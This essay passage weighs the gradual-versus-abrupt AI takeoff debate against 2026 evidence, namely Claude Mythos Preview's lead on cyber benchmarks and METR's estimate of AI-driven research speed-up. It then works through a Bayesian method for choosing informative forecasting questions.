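In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software before others could attack it. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) examined the public evidence by combining about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a known flaw). Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

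Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws in the first place. In May, 21 organisations recorded 262 per cent more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million of free use, so people were searching much harder. The maintainers of curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from the model. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

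Mythos Preview's seven-month lead is about the same as those of GPT-3 and GPT-4, so gradualists who called progress smooth despite those models can consistently still call it smooth. If believers in abrupt takeoff count Mythos Preview as a jump, they must also drop the claim that the earlier years were too quiet to test their view. Epoch AI chose cybersecurity because the announcement had drawn attention to it, and with many fields to choose from, people can usually find one in which the latest model is well ahead. Suppose a lead this large in some major field had a 40 per cent chance in a given year on the abrupt view and a 30 per cent chance on the gradual view. Seeing one would raise a 50 per cent credence in abrupt takeoff to 57 per cent.

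Forecasters also disagreed about whether Mythos Preview was a jump in general ability. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examined Anthropic's scores for its own models on an index that combines many benchmarks. Mythos Preview gained about eight points in two months, a gain that had previously taken about six months. The company's rate of progress had risen by a factor of 1.86 or 4.28, depending on which earlier model marks the change. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Mythos #3* that Ramez Naam found no acceleration once he included other companies' models, because Claude had only moved from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead. Greenblatt questioned whether Naam's analysis meant much.

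Which trend line matters depends on the dispute. Christiano's claims are about the best AI available, so a company catching up with its rivals is not a jump. Hanson's claims are about whether one developer pulls away from the rest, so the company's own trend line matters more, but he would still expect a narrow lead. Todd thought it was too early to tell whether an acceleration had begun, since Mythos was a single data point and an unusually large increase in training compute might explain it.

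Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, pointed out in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that a straight line on a graph doesn't rule out a huge jump in practical impact. Believers in abrupt takeoff often make the same argument, but to test it they have to choose a measure of that impact beforehand.

The other acceleration of 2026 matters more to the takeoff debate because it concerns AI research itself. That November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In the spring, Anthropic had attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to "human research, not AI assistance" (quoted in Forecasting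 AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*). If both accounts are right, AI began to contribute substantially within about half a year.

Christiano's view predicted something like this. He expected AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it, and in 2021 he described AI doubling the pace of research. On Yudkowsky's 2008 view, a self-improving AI should either stall or explode, so a long period at double speed would count against that view, but a few months at double speed followed by an explosion would fit it well. METR's estimate favours Christiano for now, but how strongly depends on how long this stage lasts.

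The timing fits the gradualist view less well. In Christiano's 2021 sketch, the next doubling takes six months and the one after that takes three. If the intervals keep halving, these and all later doublings fit into a single year. He also expected AI to have transformed other industries by then, but productivity is growing at an ordinary rate. METR's finding covers one company and one kind of task, so it may not be the doubling he had in mind. If it is, AI research has sped up before the rest of the economy, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected.

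Gradualists could count any pace of progress as support for their view. A steady trend looks gradual, and a doubling of the pace looks like the feedback Christiano described. Both can be evidence for gradual takeoff only if some third result, such as a leap of several years' progress at once, would be strong evidence against it. Neither side gave odds on these outcomes before 2026, so nobody can say exactly how much credit either has earned.

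### Setting expectations in advance

Forecasters can avoid this problem by agreeing on questions early and stating what they would believe after each possible answer. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute tested a way to find such questions. Its researchers asked 21 AI experts and three superforecasters what they could learn in the coming years that would significantly change their views on the risks from AI. The interviews produced 75 questions.

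Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and, for each question, what that probability would become if the answer were yes and if it were no. The researchers used these estimates to calculate how informative each question was. The average question with a 2030 deadline was nine times as informative as the popular AI questions taken from two forecasting platforms. Eight people is a small group, and how far they expect to change their minds may differ from how far they should, but the method does make them commit to an estimate for each answer.

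The same method works for takeoff. One simple way to measure how informative a question is would be the expected size of the change in credence from learning its answer. The table compares Christiano's Olympiad question with two invented ones, for someone with a 30 per cent credence in abrupt takeoff.

| Question | Probability of yes | Credence in abrupt takeoff if yes | If no | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
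| Will an AI win Olympiad gold by 2025? | 8% | 50% | 28.3% | 3.2 points |
| Will a model come two years ahead of trend on a broad measure by the end of 2028? | 12.5% | 72% | 24% | 10.5 points |
| When AI can first do all AI research, will world output still be growing by less than 5% a year? | 35% | 60% | 13.8% | 21 points |

For the second question, the person gives a jump a 30 per cent chance if takeoff will be abrupt and a 5 per cent chance if it will be gradual. The overall probability of a jump is therefore 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 12.5 per cent. A jump would raise their credence in abrupt takeoff to 0.09/0.125, or 72 per cent, and no jump would lower it to 0.21/0.875, or 24 per cent. The weighted average is 0.125 × 72 + 0.875 × 24, or 30 per cent, as the rule requires. For the third question, the probabilities are 70 per cent on the abrupt view and 20 per cent on the gradual view.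 On these figures, the third question is twice as informative as the second, because its answer is less predictable and bears directly on what the two views disagree about.

If a gradualist with a 30 per cent credence in abrupt takeoff lowered it to 24 per cent after a quiet period, but explained away any jump and stayed at 30, their average future credence would be 24.75 per cent. They would already expect to become about five points more confident in gradual takeoff by 2028.
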